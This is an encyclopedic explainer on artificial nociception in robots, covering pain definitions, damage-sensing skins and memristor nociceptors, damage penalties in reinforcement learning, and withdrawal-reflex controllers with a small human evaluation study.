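# Artificial nociception and damage-avoidance rewards in robots

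## What nociception means in a robot

Artificial nociception is a robot's detection and encoding of stimulation that damages its body or could damage it. Sensors in the skin, joints or motors produce a pain signal, a number or a train of electrical pulses that represents actual or threatened damage. A controller can use that signal to pull a fingertip back from a hot cup, or engineers can use it in training so that the robot learns to avoid hot cups. The field draws on the physiology of pain, control engineering and reinforcement learning, in which a machine improves by trial and error.

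*Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes* (Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann, 2026) describes a simple form of the chain in an industrial robot arm in Prague. The arm wears a skin of ten air-filled pads, each with a pressure sensor. While the arm carries out its task, a program compares the pressure in each pad with its value when nothing touches it. A rise of less than 6 hectopascals, roughly 0.6% of atmospheric pressure, has no effect. Above that, the program computes a "pain gain" that climbs from 0 to 1. It also interrupts the task, moves the arm away, returns it to its position before the contact and resumes the task.

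The pads and the program together form an artificial nociceptor, a sensor or circuit that signals only above a threshold. The movement is a withdrawal reflex, a fast, preset response that takes priority over the current task. Pressure on the skin is a specified hazard for this arm, meaning a kind of damage for which the designers supplied a sensor, a threshold or a reward term. The reflex does not protect the arm from an overheating motor.

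### Nociception and pain

Medicine distinguishes the injury signal from the feeling of pain, though everyday speech uses "pain" for both. In 2020 the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP) revised its definition of pain, which the World Health Organization had adopted, for the first time since 1979. It now defines pain as "an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience" of the kind that goes with real or threatened injury to the body, whether or not there is such an injury. *The Revised IASP definition of pain* (Raja, Carr and colleagues, 2020) includes a note that "Pain and nociception are different phenomena" and that pain cannot be inferred from activity in sensory neurons alone.

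IASP's *Pain Terms* (2011) defines nociception as "the neural process of encoding noxious stimuli", where a noxious stimulus is one that damages normal tissue or threatens to. *Nociception versus Pain*, a short explainer from the University of California, San Francisco, gives clinical examples of nociception and pain each occurring without the other. A patient under general anaesthesia feels no pain, but the surgeon's knife still raises their heart rate and blood pressure. Some people have pain after a stroke although no noxious stimulus is reaching them.

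Taken literally, the IASP wording rules out both nociception and pain in robots, because robots have no neurons. Engineers therefore define nociception more broadly. In *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals*, Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter (2017) define nociception in robots as a descriptor of actual or potential physical damage and keep the word "pain" for the emotional experience. Babayeva and colleagues make the same distinction. Others use "pain" more loosely. In 2016, Johannes Kuehn and Sami Haddadin of Leibniz University in Hannover presented a controller that sorts contacts into light, moderate and severe "pain". Ackerman's news report on it was headlined *Researchers Teaching Robots to Feel and React to Pain*, although Kuehn and Haddadin put "feels" in quotation marks.

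The quotation marks are appropriate. While IASP was revising its definition, it consulted the philosopher Peter Singer and two colleagues, who objected that the old wording confused what it is to be in pain with how an observer can tell. The same confusion can arise when a robot arm recoils. Its movement shows that a sensor reading crossed a threshold, but that reading alone is no reason to say the arm feels anything. The evidence supports saying only that such robots have nociception in the wider sense engineers use.

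### From nociceptor to learned avoidance in people

Human nociceptors are nerve endings with a high threshold, so they respond to strong pressure, heat or chemicals from injured tissue but not to ordinary touch. Their signals travel to the spinal cord along Aδ fibres, which have a thin insulating sheath and conduct quickly, and C fibres, which are unsheathed and slower. After an injury, the threshold often drops or the same stimulus produces a stronger response, which is why a light touch can hurt on sunburned skin. IASP calls this increased responsiveness sensitisation, and some artificial nociceptors reproduce it.

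In the spinal cord, the signal passes through several intermediate neurons to the muscles. The muscles that bend the limb contract, those that straighten it relax, and the opposite limb stiffens to hold the body up (Purves, Augustine and Fitzpatrick, 2001, *Flexion Reflex Pathways*). This can happen without the brain, though the brain adjusts how easily the circuit fires. After damage to the pathways that descend from the brain, squeezing the limb can sometimes trigger a withdrawal that would normally require a noxious stimulus.

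*Experimental nerve block study on painful withdrawal reflex responses in humans* (Thorell, Mahns and colleagues, 2024) challenges the common account that the hand moves before pain is felt. The researchers sent brief electrical pulses into the sole of the foot and recorded the muscle at the front of the shin. They collected 198 reflexes from 22 people, with delays between 65 and 137 milliseconds and a mean of 91. Volunteers who pressed a button as soon as they felt pain took about 259 milliseconds, but that includes the time it takes to move a finger, so it does not show when the pain began. The reflex needed far more current than the feeling of pain did, a median of 13.5 milliamperes against 2.0, and people rated fewer than 5% of the reflexes as painless. Thorell and colleagues conclude that the reflex did not occur before pain was felt. However, their thresholds show only that a stimulus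 strong enough to move the leg was nearly always strong enough to hurt, not which came first on any one trial.

The signal also goes up to the brain, where it has longer-lasting effects. Seymour's *Pain*, a review of the brain's pain system, gives the example of a child who touches a hot stove. Pulling the hand away limits one burn, but the child benefits more from leaving stoves alone on all later occasions. On this view, pain is mainly a teaching signal, so a robot with only a reflex has copied the less important part of the system.

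### Bodies without the signal

Nociception helps protect joints, and people who lose it or never have it can develop severe joint damage. In a Charcot joint, which the neurologist Jean-Martin Charcot first described in 1868, bone and cartilage break down until the joint becomes unstable and may collapse. The patient has little or no sensation in the joint and keeps loading it. In adults, the underlying nerve damage can come from diabetes, alcoholism or infections such as leprosy. In children, the cause can be congenital insensitivity to pain, a group of inherited disorders that affects perhaps one person in a million.

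*Spectrum of neuropathic skeletal injuries in children* (Bonanno, O'Keane and colleagues, 2025) lists the injuries of one boy with such a disorder. At three he broke a shin bone and developed a Charcot joint in his left ankle. At five, part of the bone in his left knee died. His right ankle was damaged at six, and at fifteen he needed surgery to fuse much of his spine.

Doctors still disagree about how much of this destruction the missing signal explains. In one theory, the damage comes from repeated small injuries that the patient never notices. In another, the nerves that control blood flow fail, so more blood reaches the bone, the body resorbs it faster, and the weakened bone breaks under minor stress. Bonanno and colleagues think both probably contribute. They also describe experiments from the early 1900s in which researchers cut the sensory nerve roots of cats. The numb limbs developed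 the disease only after the researchers subjected the cats to repeated trauma.

Only the injury theory applies to machines, since they have no blood supply to disturb. The cats show that numbness does harm if something keeps loading the numb part. Maass (2026), in *Nociception as a Control Primitive*, treats the Charcot patient as the clinical counterpart of a machine that has to work for years in a single body that wears. A robot that repeats one motion thousands of times a day is in that position unless its controller receives some measure of the wear the motion causes.

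Babayeva and colleagues recall that the robots in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* (*Rossum's Universal Robots*), which gave robots their name, feel almost no bodily pain and so fail to protect themselves from damage. One character, Dr. Gall, wants to make them sensitive to pain as an automatic safeguard. Kuehn gave Ackerman much the same reason for the Hannover controller, and added that more and more robots work close to humans, where undetected damage to a robot can cause an accident.

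### Reinforcement learning in outline

To go beyond reflexes and learn to avoid damage, as a child learns to avoid hot stoves, a robot needs a way to learn from consequences, such as reinforcement learning. At each moment the robot has a state, in practice a list of numbers such as joint angles, speeds and skin pressures. It takes an action, such as sending a command to each motor, and then receives a reward, a single number that the designers compute from what happened. The reward is positive for progress on the task and negative for something unwanted. A damage penalty is a negative reward for being damaged or close to it. The policy is the rule that picks an action based on the state, and it is now usually a neural network. Training adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time.

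Later rewards normally count for less than immediate ones. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the quantity that training tries to maximise is

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The value of a state, V(s), is the amount of this discounted reward that the robot can expect from that state onwards if it keeps to its policy.

Values solve a problem that Seymour describes for pain. Suppose a series of five actions ends in a harmful contact. Which of the five was the mistake? Waiting for the end and blaming the last one would often be wrong. The usual method compares predictions at successive steps instead. After each action it computes a prediction error,

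δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where s is the old state and s′ the new one, and moves V(s) a fraction of the way towards the corrected figure. Take a damage penalty of −10 at the fifth action, γ = 0.9, a fraction of one half, and values that all start at zero. On the first run only the state just before the contact changes, from 0 to −5. On the second run the state before that one changes too, to −2.25, because it now leads somewhere with a bad value. If the robot kept repeating the sequence, the warning would spread back until the first state had a value of about −6.6. The robot can then turn aside at the start, long before anything touches it.

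The discount factor γ determines how much a later damage penalty lowers the value of earlier states. With γ = 0.5, the first state's value would end up at about −0.6, and a modest task reward would outweigh it. A robot trained this way gives little weight to delayed damage, which is a problem for parts that wear out slowly.

Many robot systems use an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates values. The critic's prediction error corrects the actor by making an action more likely if it turned out better than predicted and less likely if it turned out worse. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common method of this type, also limits how much the policy can change in one update.

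All this takes a great many attempts, and a real robot would break during the bad ones. Engineers therefore train mostly in simulation, where thousands of copies of the robot can fall over without damaging any hardware, and then transfer the finished policy to the real robot. They vary masses, friction and other properties from copy to copy so that the policy tolerates differences between the simulated body and the real one. A simulated robot can be harmed only in ways that somebody wrote into the simulator or the reward. Maass also points out that a policy trained on many bodies encodes general assumptions about bodies but no information about the particular one it will run in.

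### Three uses of a pain signal

In a reflex, the pain signal triggers a movement. The designers fix the threshold and the response, so the robot reacts the same way however much the task is worth at that moment. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues found in 2017 that roboticists used nociceptive signals mainly for such reflexes. Punishment in robot learning was typically a number with little or no relation to what the robot's body could sense.

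They proposed combining the two so that the pain signal shapes learning. The signal can serve as a damage penalty, or as an additional input that gives the policy the current reading when it picks an action. Either way, the signal affects behavior through training, and the robot may learn to avoid contacts that would have triggered a reflex.

A pain signal can also restrict a robot's choices. The robot then maximises its task reward while keeping expected or felt damage under a limit. Maass's simulated agents, for example, choose the mix of activities that gives the most reward among those whose total felt damage stays under the limit.

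A penalty on a pain signal and a limit on it can lead to different behaviour from the same readings. For example, a gripper might get a reward of 5 points and a pain signal of 0.6 from a hard grip, and 2 points and a signal of 0.1 from a gentle one. If each unit of pain signal subtracts 4 points, the hard grip scores 2.6 and the gentle one 1.6, so the robot always grips hard. Scaling up both rewards widens that gap. If the average signal is instead limited to 0.4, the robot can grip hard at most 60% of the time, however large the rewards are.

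A ceiling also has a weakness. The signal in Maass's model rises with the activity that causes it and fades when the activity stops, so an agent that uses only its latest reading will then have no reason to avoid starting again. His agents need retention, which means keeping a record of which activity caused the signal after the signal has faded.

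## Sensors that turn pressure, heat and cuts into a pain signal

Reflexes, damage penalties and damage limits all need a sensor to produce the pain signal. The sensor converts a physical stimulus into an electrical quantity and compares it with a threshold. It then encodes the result, often as a train of pulses, and sends it to a computer or motor.

### From stimulus to signal

A transducer converts a stimulus such as pressure into an electrical signal. *A Bioinspired Perceptual Sensor for Spatiotemporal Decoding of Haptic and Pain Stimuli* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a sensor for artificial legs, first tried on a humanoid robot, that contains two kinds of transducer. One is a layer of porous graphene in silicone rubber whose electrical resistance falls under pressure. It responds in 31 milliseconds and keeps signalling for as long as the pressure lasts. The other is a piezoelectric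 film, which generates a voltage under pressure. It responds in 5 milliseconds, but only to changes in pressure, so its signal soon stops under a steady load. Qiu and colleagues take the pain signal from the slower graphene layer and feed it into a transistor that adds up repeated presses, much as pain builds up in people when a stimulus repeats.

To detect heat, the robot arm in *High-Reliability Thermoreceptors with Minimal Temporal and Spatial Variations Through Photo-Induced Patterning Thermoelectrics* uses a thermoelectric sensor, which produces a voltage when one end is hotter than the other. An amplifier raises the voltage, and if the result exceeds a set level, a control module starts the arm's servo motor, which makes a fixed movement. If the arm warms slowly and evenly, the sensor can't detect the heat, however hot the arm gets, because both ends reach the same temperature and the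 voltage disappears.

*Bio‐Inspired Multi‐Mode Pain‐Perceptual System (MMPPS) with Noxious Stimuli Warning, Damage Localization* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) describes a skin for a robotic finger that detects cuts using droplets of liquid metal about 10 micrometres across. Each droplet has an insulating coat of oxide. A blade breaks the coats, the metal runs together, and the resistance between neighbouring electrodes drops from millions of ohms to less than 100 in under 1.2 milliseconds. A strong current then breaks the metal path again so that the sensor can register another cut. The electrodes form a grid, and the crossing with the lowest resistance marks the cut, but only roughly, because current also leaks through neighbouring crossings. Intact skin and a snapped wire both have high resistance, so the readings can't distinguish a working sensor on undamaged skin from a disconnected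 one.

Once a reading has crossed the threshold, some designs pass it on as it is. Others convert it into pulses, or spikes, whose rate rises with the strength of the stimulus, as it does in nerves. Li and colleagues did this with a standard mathematical model of a neuron. Pressure below the threshold gave 8 spikes per second, pressure above it gave 28, and a scalpel cut gave 70. To move the robot's finger, a computer program read the resistance and commanded the motor. This reflex did not use the spikes, which were meant for a future prosthesis connected to human nerves.

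### The Hong Kong skin

An electronic skin from Xinge Yu's group at City University of Hong Kong sends pressure readings as spikes. The group described it in "A neuromorphic robotic electronic skin with active pain and injury perception", published in 2025 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. "Neuromorphic" means modelled on nerves. *Biomimetic Tactile Systems of Electronic Skin*, a doctoral thesis that Yu supervised, gives the skin's resolution as 10 millinewtons, about the weight of a one-gram object.

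According to the technology site TechSpot, the bottom layer is a stretchable polymer with pressure sensors in it. Conductive polymers link the sensors to a circuit that turns force into voltage spikes. Another layer of electronics filters these signals before they reach the robot's central controller, where software handles more complex behaviour.

The rate of the spikes encodes the pressure, while each spike's shape, height and duration identify the sensor that sent it. This lets the skin merge the signals of many sensors into a single channel, which saves wiring. This merging may also explain why, as The Debrief reports, several contacts at once can confuse the system.

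Every sensor also sends a regular pulse when nothing is touching it, to show that it still works. If a blade cuts through a sensor or its connection, the pulses stop, and the system marks that sensor's position as damaged or disconnected. This prevents a broken wire from being mistaken for healthy skin, which can happen in the liquid-metal design. However, the system cannot distinguish a cut from a loose connector, and it detects a cut only after the damage is done. The skin consists of tiles with magnetic contacts that align the wiring automatically, so someone can pull off a dead tile and snap on a new one, which then registers its own identity code.

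Pressure above a preset threshold triggers a pain signal. City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge’s Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) reports that persistent pressure can also trigger a withdrawal reflex. In tests, a robotic arm wearing the e-skin recoiled from excessive pressure.

News accounts differ on how the signal travels from skin to motor. In New Atlas' *What happens if robots learn to feel physical harm?* and in *New robotic skin lets humanoid robots sense pain and react instantly* (2026), it goes straight to the motors. TechSpot reports that a processing unit first checks the pressure against the threshold, then triggers the movement without the central controller. The accounts from Hong Kong support the point on which all three agree, that the central controller is not involved. The thesis describes "local motor responses", and the university describes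 a reflex "without central processing". Neither mentions a direct wire from sensor to motor, which is very unlikely because some circuit has to compare the pressure with the threshold. "Straight to the motors" probably means that the signal bypasses the robot's main computer. New Atlas is also the least accurate of these sources, since it wrongly credits the skin to the Technical University of Munich.

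The skin senses only pressure, so a hot plate touching it gently or a corrosive liquid will not produce a pain signal until it destroys a sensor and that sensor's pulses stop. TechSpot notes that adding temperature or chemical sensing would require more processing layers to keep the signals separate.

### Electrical memory and sensitisation

A preset threshold also leaves out sensitisation after an injury. A designer can program sensitisation into a computer, but some electronic components produce it without programming because their response depends on what happened to them earlier.

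One such component is the memristor, a resistor whose resistance depends on the voltages it has already received. *A Bioinspired Artificial Injury Response System Based on a Robust Polymer Memristor* (Xu, Cho and colleagues, 2022) describes one made from a polymer film about 200 nanometres thick between a silver and a platinum electrode. The film normally insulates. Under a high enough voltage, silver atoms lose an electron, drift through the polymer as ions and collect on the platinum. There they build up into a filament that connects the two electrodes and lets current flow. In slow tests this happened at about 3.4 volts, which serves as the pain threshold. When the voltage drops, the filament breaks up and the film insulates again.

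The device behaves like a nociceptor because its filament grows and decays. A weak voltage never grows the filament far enough to bridge the gap, so the device has a threshold. After a strong pulse, some silver stays in the gap for a while, so a weaker pulse can complete the bridge and the device is sensitised. As the silver disperses, the threshold returns to normal, which is called relaxation. Xu and colleagues add one more feature, the absence of adaptation. Most touch receptors respond less and less to a continuing stimulus, but a nociceptor has to keep firing while the harm goes on.

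Polymer memristors typically survive between 100 and 1,000 switching cycles, so a robot that bumps into things daily would soon wear out a nociceptor made from one. The group's new device lasted for more than a million cycles, while a polymer memristor they built from a common plastic for comparison broke down after about 150. They also found that the device needs a higher voltage to switch when the voltage rises faster. A sharp knock might therefore produce no pain signal, even at a peak voltage that would trigger one if reached slowly.

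A memtransistor has a third terminal, the gate. In an ordinary transistor, the gate voltage controls the current between the other two terminals, and the effect ends when the voltage is removed. In *Self healable neuromorphic memtransistor elements for decentralized sensory signal processing in robotics*, John, Tiwari and colleagues (2020) put a gel full of mobile ions between the gate and the semiconductor. A voltage pulse on the gate pushes ions against the semiconductor, which then conducts better. The ions take time to drift back, so the current depends on recent pulses as well as the present one.

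The researchers set the pain threshold at a current of 3.3 milliamperes. About 50 consecutive 1-volt pulses failed to reach it. After a 3-second shock of 2.25 volts, which represented an injury, the same kind of pulses crossed the threshold within 20 pulses and the current peaked at 4.3 milliamperes. A 2.5-volt shock raised the peak to 5.2 milliamperes. The sensitivity faded over several minutes, or faster if the researchers applied a voltage of the opposite sign. The effect of a single short pulse faded much sooner. A pulse too weak to produce a marked response by itself produced one if it followed a strong pulse within 10 milliseconds, but not after a longer gap.

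These "injuries" were voltage shocks, so the experiment shows only that the component has the right kind of memory. A blade that cuts the skin can also cut the nociceptor, so John and colleagues chose a gel that flows back together at room temperature. They made knife cuts 10 micrometres wide in 20 devices, and 19 worked again after 24 hours. The devices in that test were memtransistors that the group had turned into artificial synapses by using stronger voltages to give them a lasting memory.

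The synapses can partly compensate while a nociceptor isn't working. The researchers paired the pain signal with a touch pattern representing a very sharp pencil tip. After three repetitions, the synapses responded strongly to that pattern even without the pain signal, and only weakly to patterns for blunter tips. On a robot arm, 16 nociceptors and 16 synapses together triggered an escape movement. The threshold and the memory were in the skin, but the reflex still went through an Arduino, a small hobbyist computer programmed to relay the signals and act as the neurons. The arm therefore only partly fits John and colleagues' description of intelligence at the sensor without a central processor.

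### A threshold that falls after a cut

Li and colleagues tied sensitisation to a real cut. Their skin combines the liquid-metal cut sensor, a pressure sensor and a memristor, all connected in parallel, so that an instrument measures one combined resistance R:

1/R = 1/C + 1/M + 1/P

C is the resistance of the cut sensor, M that of the memristor and P that of the pressure sensor. The system produces a pain signal whenever R drops below 2.9 kilohms. In healthy skin, C and M are in the millions of ohms and barely affect R, which is practically equal to P. P is 12 kilohms when nothing touches the skin and falls to 2.9 kilohms at a pressure of 150 kilopascals, about that of a 1.5-kilogram weight resting on one square centimetre.

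After a cut, the apparatus resets the cut sensor and applies a voltage that switches the memristor to 4.1 kilohms. With no load, R is now about 3.1 kilohms according to the formula (the researchers measured 3.3), just above the limit, which has not changed. P now has to fall only to about 9.9 kilohms, rather than 2.9, to cause a pain signal, and a touch of 1.5 kilopascals, a hundredth of the original threshold, is enough to do that. The memristor's resistance rose slowly over the following hours, and 12 hours after the cut it took 40 kilopascals to trigger the signal.

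The group repeated the sequence on a robotic hand by stretching a rubber ring around one finger. The ring was 12 centimetres long at rest, and the finger straightened to escape when the ring reached 22.2 centimetres. Minutes after a cut, the finger straightened at 14.8 centimetres, and after 12 hours it straightened at 20.6 centimetres.

The memristor's recovery imitates healing, but it happens whether or not the cut has closed. Li and colleagues describe the last phase as healing only "if using self-healing materials". On ordinary silicone, the threshold would return towards normal while the cut was still open, and the skin would lose its extra protection too early. The Hong Kong skin avoids this problem because a cut sensor sends no signal until someone replaces the tile. However, nothing in the published descriptions suggests that the neighbouring tiles become more sensitive in the meantime.

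### The hand that withdraws from a needle

All the pressure thresholds described so far can miss sharp objects. A needle can puncture a robot's skin with very little force, and a sensor that averages force over a square centimetre will hardly react. A threshold low enough to detect the needle would make the robot flinch from nearly everything it picks up.

A robot hand reported in November 2026 measures more than force. The Polish journalist Łysoń (2026), in *Sztuczna skóra zaczyna czuć. Robot złapał grafit z ołówka i cofnął rękę*, traces it to a paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* from China's Southern University of Science and Technology and partner institutions. Their NI-skin has flexible electrodes on a soft gel that contains charged particles, and pressure changes the electrical response where the two meet. It has more than 10,000 sensing points, up to 1,110 per square centimetre,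 with neighbouring points about 0.3 millimetres apart. Each point has its own signal frequency, so the electronics can read many at once, which is faster than reading them in turn, and deliver a complete pressure map every 10 milliseconds.

The pain signal depends on how hard the contact is, how small an area it covers, and how quickly the pressure pattern changes. These cues can distinguish a needle from a pencil lead, although both are thin. A lead lying across a fingertip spreads its load along a line of sensing points, while a needle tip puts nearly all of it on one or two. The hand held a 0.5-millimetre lead and a soft 0.2-millimetre solder wire, and its fingers adjusted when a person bent the wire. It loosened its grip on a spiny chestnut and pulled back from a needle before the point pierced the skin.

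The team then switched the protection off and repeated the contact. The hand kept moving, and the needle destroyed some of the sensing points. Of these designs, the NI-skin has the strongest evidence that it prevents damage, because the team tested the same contact with and without the reflex. The other experiments show that a signal made an arm recoil, but not whether the contact would have done any harm.

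Łysoń points out that the demonstrations do not establish reliability in everyday work, where dirt and thousands of hours of bending and rubbing could change the readings. The encoding electronics are still bulky. All three cues are based on pressure, so a smooth, hot pan resting evenly on the palm would not register as harmful.

### False alarms and missed damage

Researchers have not agreed on the pressure at which a robot's pain signal should begin. Qiu and colleagues set their threshold at 12.8 kilopascals, and Li and colleagues set theirs at 150, nearly twelve times higher. The difference is partly due to what the sensors protect. In an artificial leg, pressure on the stump can cause ulcers, so it makes sense for the signal to begin at a low pressure. Li and colleagues took their threshold from earlier work on a prosthetic hand.

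The Hong Kong team calibrated its threshold against the pressure that people usually find painful, which is a questionable basis for a machine because human pain thresholds suit human tissue. A thin polymer skin might tear at much lower pressures, while a steel gripper can withstand much higher ones. For the test on the robotic hand, Li and colleagues instead chose a threshold based on the hand's strength. That method is sounder, but it requires knowing the load at which the hand starts to sustain damage.

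Even a well-chosen threshold produces errors, because harmless and harmful contacts overlap. A firm grip on a heavy tool may press harder than an edge that slices the skin. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more damage. False alarms can outnumber real ones even when few harmless contacts trigger them. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 contacts a day, of which two are harmful, and its threshold catches both but also reacts to 1% of the harmless ones. The robot will stop work about twelve times a day, and about ten of those stops will be false alarms. Sensitisation adds more false alarms by deliberately lowering the threshold around an injury. At 1.5 kilopascals, roughly 15 grams on a square centimetre, the injured finger can hardly hold anything without triggering a pain signal, so protecting the wound makes the hand less useful.

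Missed damage is easier to identify afterwards than a false alarm. In the Hong Kong skin, it would appear as a tile whose pulses stop without an earlier pain signal. This can mean that the threshold was too high or that the skin cannot sense the cause, such as heat. After a false alarm, the robot withdraws with its skin intact, just as it does when the reflex has prevented damage. To tell these two cases apart, someone has to repeat the contact with the protection switched off and risk damage, as the Chinese team did with its needle.

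## Withdrawal reflexes: from pain signal to movement

A pain signal shows that a contact is too hard or too hot. The controller then has to work out which joints to move, how far and how fast, and what to do about the unfinished task. Early robot reflexes mostly skipped this step, and a single force sensor triggered a stored movement. Kuehn and Haddadin (2016), in *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, proposed a graded response that moves the arm farther and faster when the pain signal is stronger. Ackerman contrasts their system with an earlier reflex controller from Stanford and Rome, which kept an arm from hitting people but protected the arm itself only as a side effect.

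### Four signals from a virtual skin

The system starts with a skin that exists only as a mathematical model. It is 20 millimetres thick, and its three layers of 2, 4 and 14 millimetres have roughly the proportions of the layers in human skin. Simulated neurons fill it, about ten to the cubic centimetre and slightly more in the deeper layers. An object that presses into the skin stimulates the neurons in and around the dent. In the top layer their number is

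n = ρ · πδ(2Rδ − δ²)

where ρ is the density of neurons, δ the depth of the dent and R the radius of the object. The dent widens as it deepens, so the count grows roughly with the square of the depth. By this formula a ball with a radius of 10 centimetres stimulates about 6 neurons at a depth of 1 millimetre and about 25 at 2 millimetres.

Each neuron is either idle, firing or resting. Once stimulated, it fires for a fixed time at a fixed strength and then rests, regardless of what is pressing on it. The strength of a contact is therefore represented only by how many neurons fire and how often.

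The program derives four signals from this model. The depth signal is the count above, and the speed signal is its rate of change. The stress signal uses the same count with the depth doubled, because pressure reaches well below the object that causes it. The repetition signal grows with the force and speed of each new push and fades between pushes.

The stress signal also determines the pain class. In the "no pain" class, which includes soft touches, the arm treats the contact as a disturbance, pushes back against it and continues its task. In light pain, it retreats smoothly until the contact ends, then returns. In moderate pain, it retreats faster and farther. In severe pain, it abandons the task. An arm in a higher class must recover completely before it resumes normal operation, which prevents it from switching back and forth between two responses when the pressure fluctuates around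 a threshold.

### From pain signal to motor torque

Kuehn and Haddadin's arm uses impedance control, in which the motors imitate springs. Each joint has a target angle, and the farther the joint is from its target, the harder the motor pulls it back. The torque that the motors should produce is

τ = K(q* − q) − Dv + f + g

where q is the joint's present angle, q* its target, K the stiffness of the imitated spring, v the joint's speed and D the damping that slows it down. The term g holds up the arm's own weight, and f is an extra torque. (The paper prints the damping term with a plus sign, but damping has to oppose the motion.)

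The pain signals change q*, K and f. The target q* moves away from the contact at a speed proportional to the stress signal, so a press twice as strong moves it twice as fast, and a longer press moves it farther. The spring then pulls the arm after the target. At a stiffness of 500 newton-metres per radian, the value in the hardware tests, moving the target by 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) adds a pull of 50 newton-metres. After the contact ends, the target drifts back to where it was.

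The stiffness K rises with the repetition signal, up to a ceiling, so an arm that has been hit several times follows its retreating target more closely. This is a simple form of sensitisation. A stiffer arm also pushes harder against anything that blocks its retreat, a drawback the paper does not discuss.

The depth and speed signals set the extra torque f, which pushes the arm directly away from the contact. This torque acts immediately, while the target takes time to move. In the "no pain" class, f instead builds up gradually to cancel the disturbance. Higher pain classes use larger multipliers for all three changes and recover more slowly.

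### The hot cup and the limp arm

For the physical tests, Kuehn and Haddadin mounted a BioTac sensor on the end of a KUKA LWR4+, a lightweight arm with seven joints. The BioTac is an artificial fingertip that measures pressure and temperature, among other things. Its pressure reading replaced the stress signal, and a simple counter replaced the repetition signal. The depth and speed signals had no replacement, so the virtual skin and the extra torque f have been tested only in simulation.

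The arm had to hold a posture while a person pressed its fingertip. A light press moved the joints' targets and stiffened the joints slightly. When a press was classed as moderate, the same pressure moved the targets 1.5 times as fast, and they returned with half the acceleration. Over a series of light presses, the target movement and the stiffening accumulated until the contact ended.

The researchers then held a plastic cup of freshly boiled water against the fingertip, touching it lightly so that the pressure would not trigger a separate reflex. The arm moved every joint back by 5 degrees and waited 4 seconds, then returned if the temperature signal had stopped falling. Kuehn and Haddadin found the angle and the waiting time by trial. Unlike the response to pressure, this one is fixed, so a scalding cup causes the same movement as one just hot enough to cross the threshold. The signal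 follows changes in temperature, not the temperature itself, so the fingertip could miss slow warming, as the thermoelectric sensor does.

In the severe class, the arm goes limp. Its motors only support its own weight and damp its motion, and it cannot return to the task until a human intervenes. A limp arm won't drive itself farther into an obstacle, and a person can easily push it aside, but it can't pull away from something hot that is resting against it.

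As in most of the skin experiments, nobody repeated the contacts with the reflex switched off, so the tests do not show that the reflex prevents damage.

### Three ways to pull an arm back

Kuehn and Haddadin's arm had a sensor only at its tip, so the direction of retreat was fairly obvious. An arm covered in skin can retreat in more ways. Babayeva and colleagues compared three in July 2026 on the Prague arm, a UR10e with six joints.

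The arm's pain gain G depends on the rise in pressure p in one skin pad, in hectopascals:

- G = 0 below 6
- G = 0.35 · S((p − 6)/6) from 6 to 12
- G = 0.35 + 0.65 · S((p − 12)/8) from 12 to 20
- G = 1 from 20 upwards

S is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1. It comes from the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−3(x − 0.5))), rescaled so that it starts at exactly 0 and ends at exactly 1:

S(x) = (σ(x) − σ(0)) / (σ(1) − σ(0))

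The figure of 0.35 comes from an experiment on people. At one and two times a volunteer's pain threshold, the arm did not measurably move. At three times the threshold, the elbow bent by about 2.3 degrees, which is about 35% of the roughly 6.5 degrees it bent at four times the threshold. The team chose the pressure limits of 6, 12 and 20 hectopascals by trial for this robot and this skin.

The uniform reflex does not depend on the gain or on where the arm is touched. Any press above 6 hectopascals turns the base of the arm by 20 degrees, the shoulder by 35, the elbow by 73 and the first wrist joint by 36.5, which pulls the arm in towards its base.

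The location-dependent reflex imitates the human one. Each joint moves by the gain, times a weight that depends on where the contact is and how hard, times a maximum angle taken from the range of human joints. Take a press of 14 hectopascals on the elbow. It lies a quarter of the way from 12 to 20, where S is about 0.218, so

G = 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.218 ≈ 0.492

For a hard press on the elbow, the weights are 0 for the base, 0.8 for the shoulder, 1 for the elbow and 0.4 for the wrist. The maximum angles of the shoulder, elbow and wrist are 70, 146 and 73 degrees. Each joint moves by 0.492 times its weight times its maximum angle, so the shoulder moves about 28 degrees, the elbow about 72 and the wrist about 14, while the base stays still.

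The gain rises smoothly with pressure, but the movement jumps at 12 hectopascals because the weights change abruptly there. A press on the elbow bends it by about 41 degrees just below that pressure and about 51 degrees just above it. The pattern of joints comes from human reflexes, but the movements are far larger because they are scaled to how far a human joint can turn. The strongest stimulus in the human experiment bent the elbow by 6.5 degrees, while the robot's elbow can bend by 146 degrees.

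The Cartesian reflex, which is not based on human anatomy, moves the touched pad away from the contact at right angles to the pad's surface, at a speed proportional to the gain. The program calculates the joint speeds for this motion using the Jacobian, a matrix that relates joint speeds to the speed of a point on the arm. It then sends them to the motors for half a second.

If a new or stronger contact occurs during a reflex, the program can update the movement. The skin delivers a reading about every 40 milliseconds, which limits how fast the robot can start or update a reflex. The readings also depend on the contact area, the location on the pad and the robot's speed, so the same force can produce different gains.

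### What people made of the reflexes

Fifteen people, nine of whom had never dealt with a robot arm before, tried all three reflexes in varying order. While the arm traced a figure of eight, they used one finger to touch whichever pad had turned from blue to red, varying the pressure. They spent about five minutes with each reflex and touched the arm at least ten times.

At the end, participants chose the uniform reflex as the one that felt safest, by seven votes over the runner-up. It also came first for "most natural" and "most human-like", but only by one or two votes. Their comments suggest that they preferred it because it was predictable. After a few touches they knew what the arm would do, which made it feel safer, even to some who found it repetitive. The Cartesian reflex came first for "most appropriate reaction to touch" by one vote, though people found it abrupt. The location-dependent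 reflex, which is the closest to human biology, did not come first on any question.

Fifteen people is a very small sample, and the safety result is less solid than the vote suggests. After each reflex, the participants also filled in the Godspeed questionnaire, a standard set of rating scales for robots, and the three reflexes scored almost the same for perceived safety. The preference may be slight, since it appeared only when people had to choose between the reflexes.

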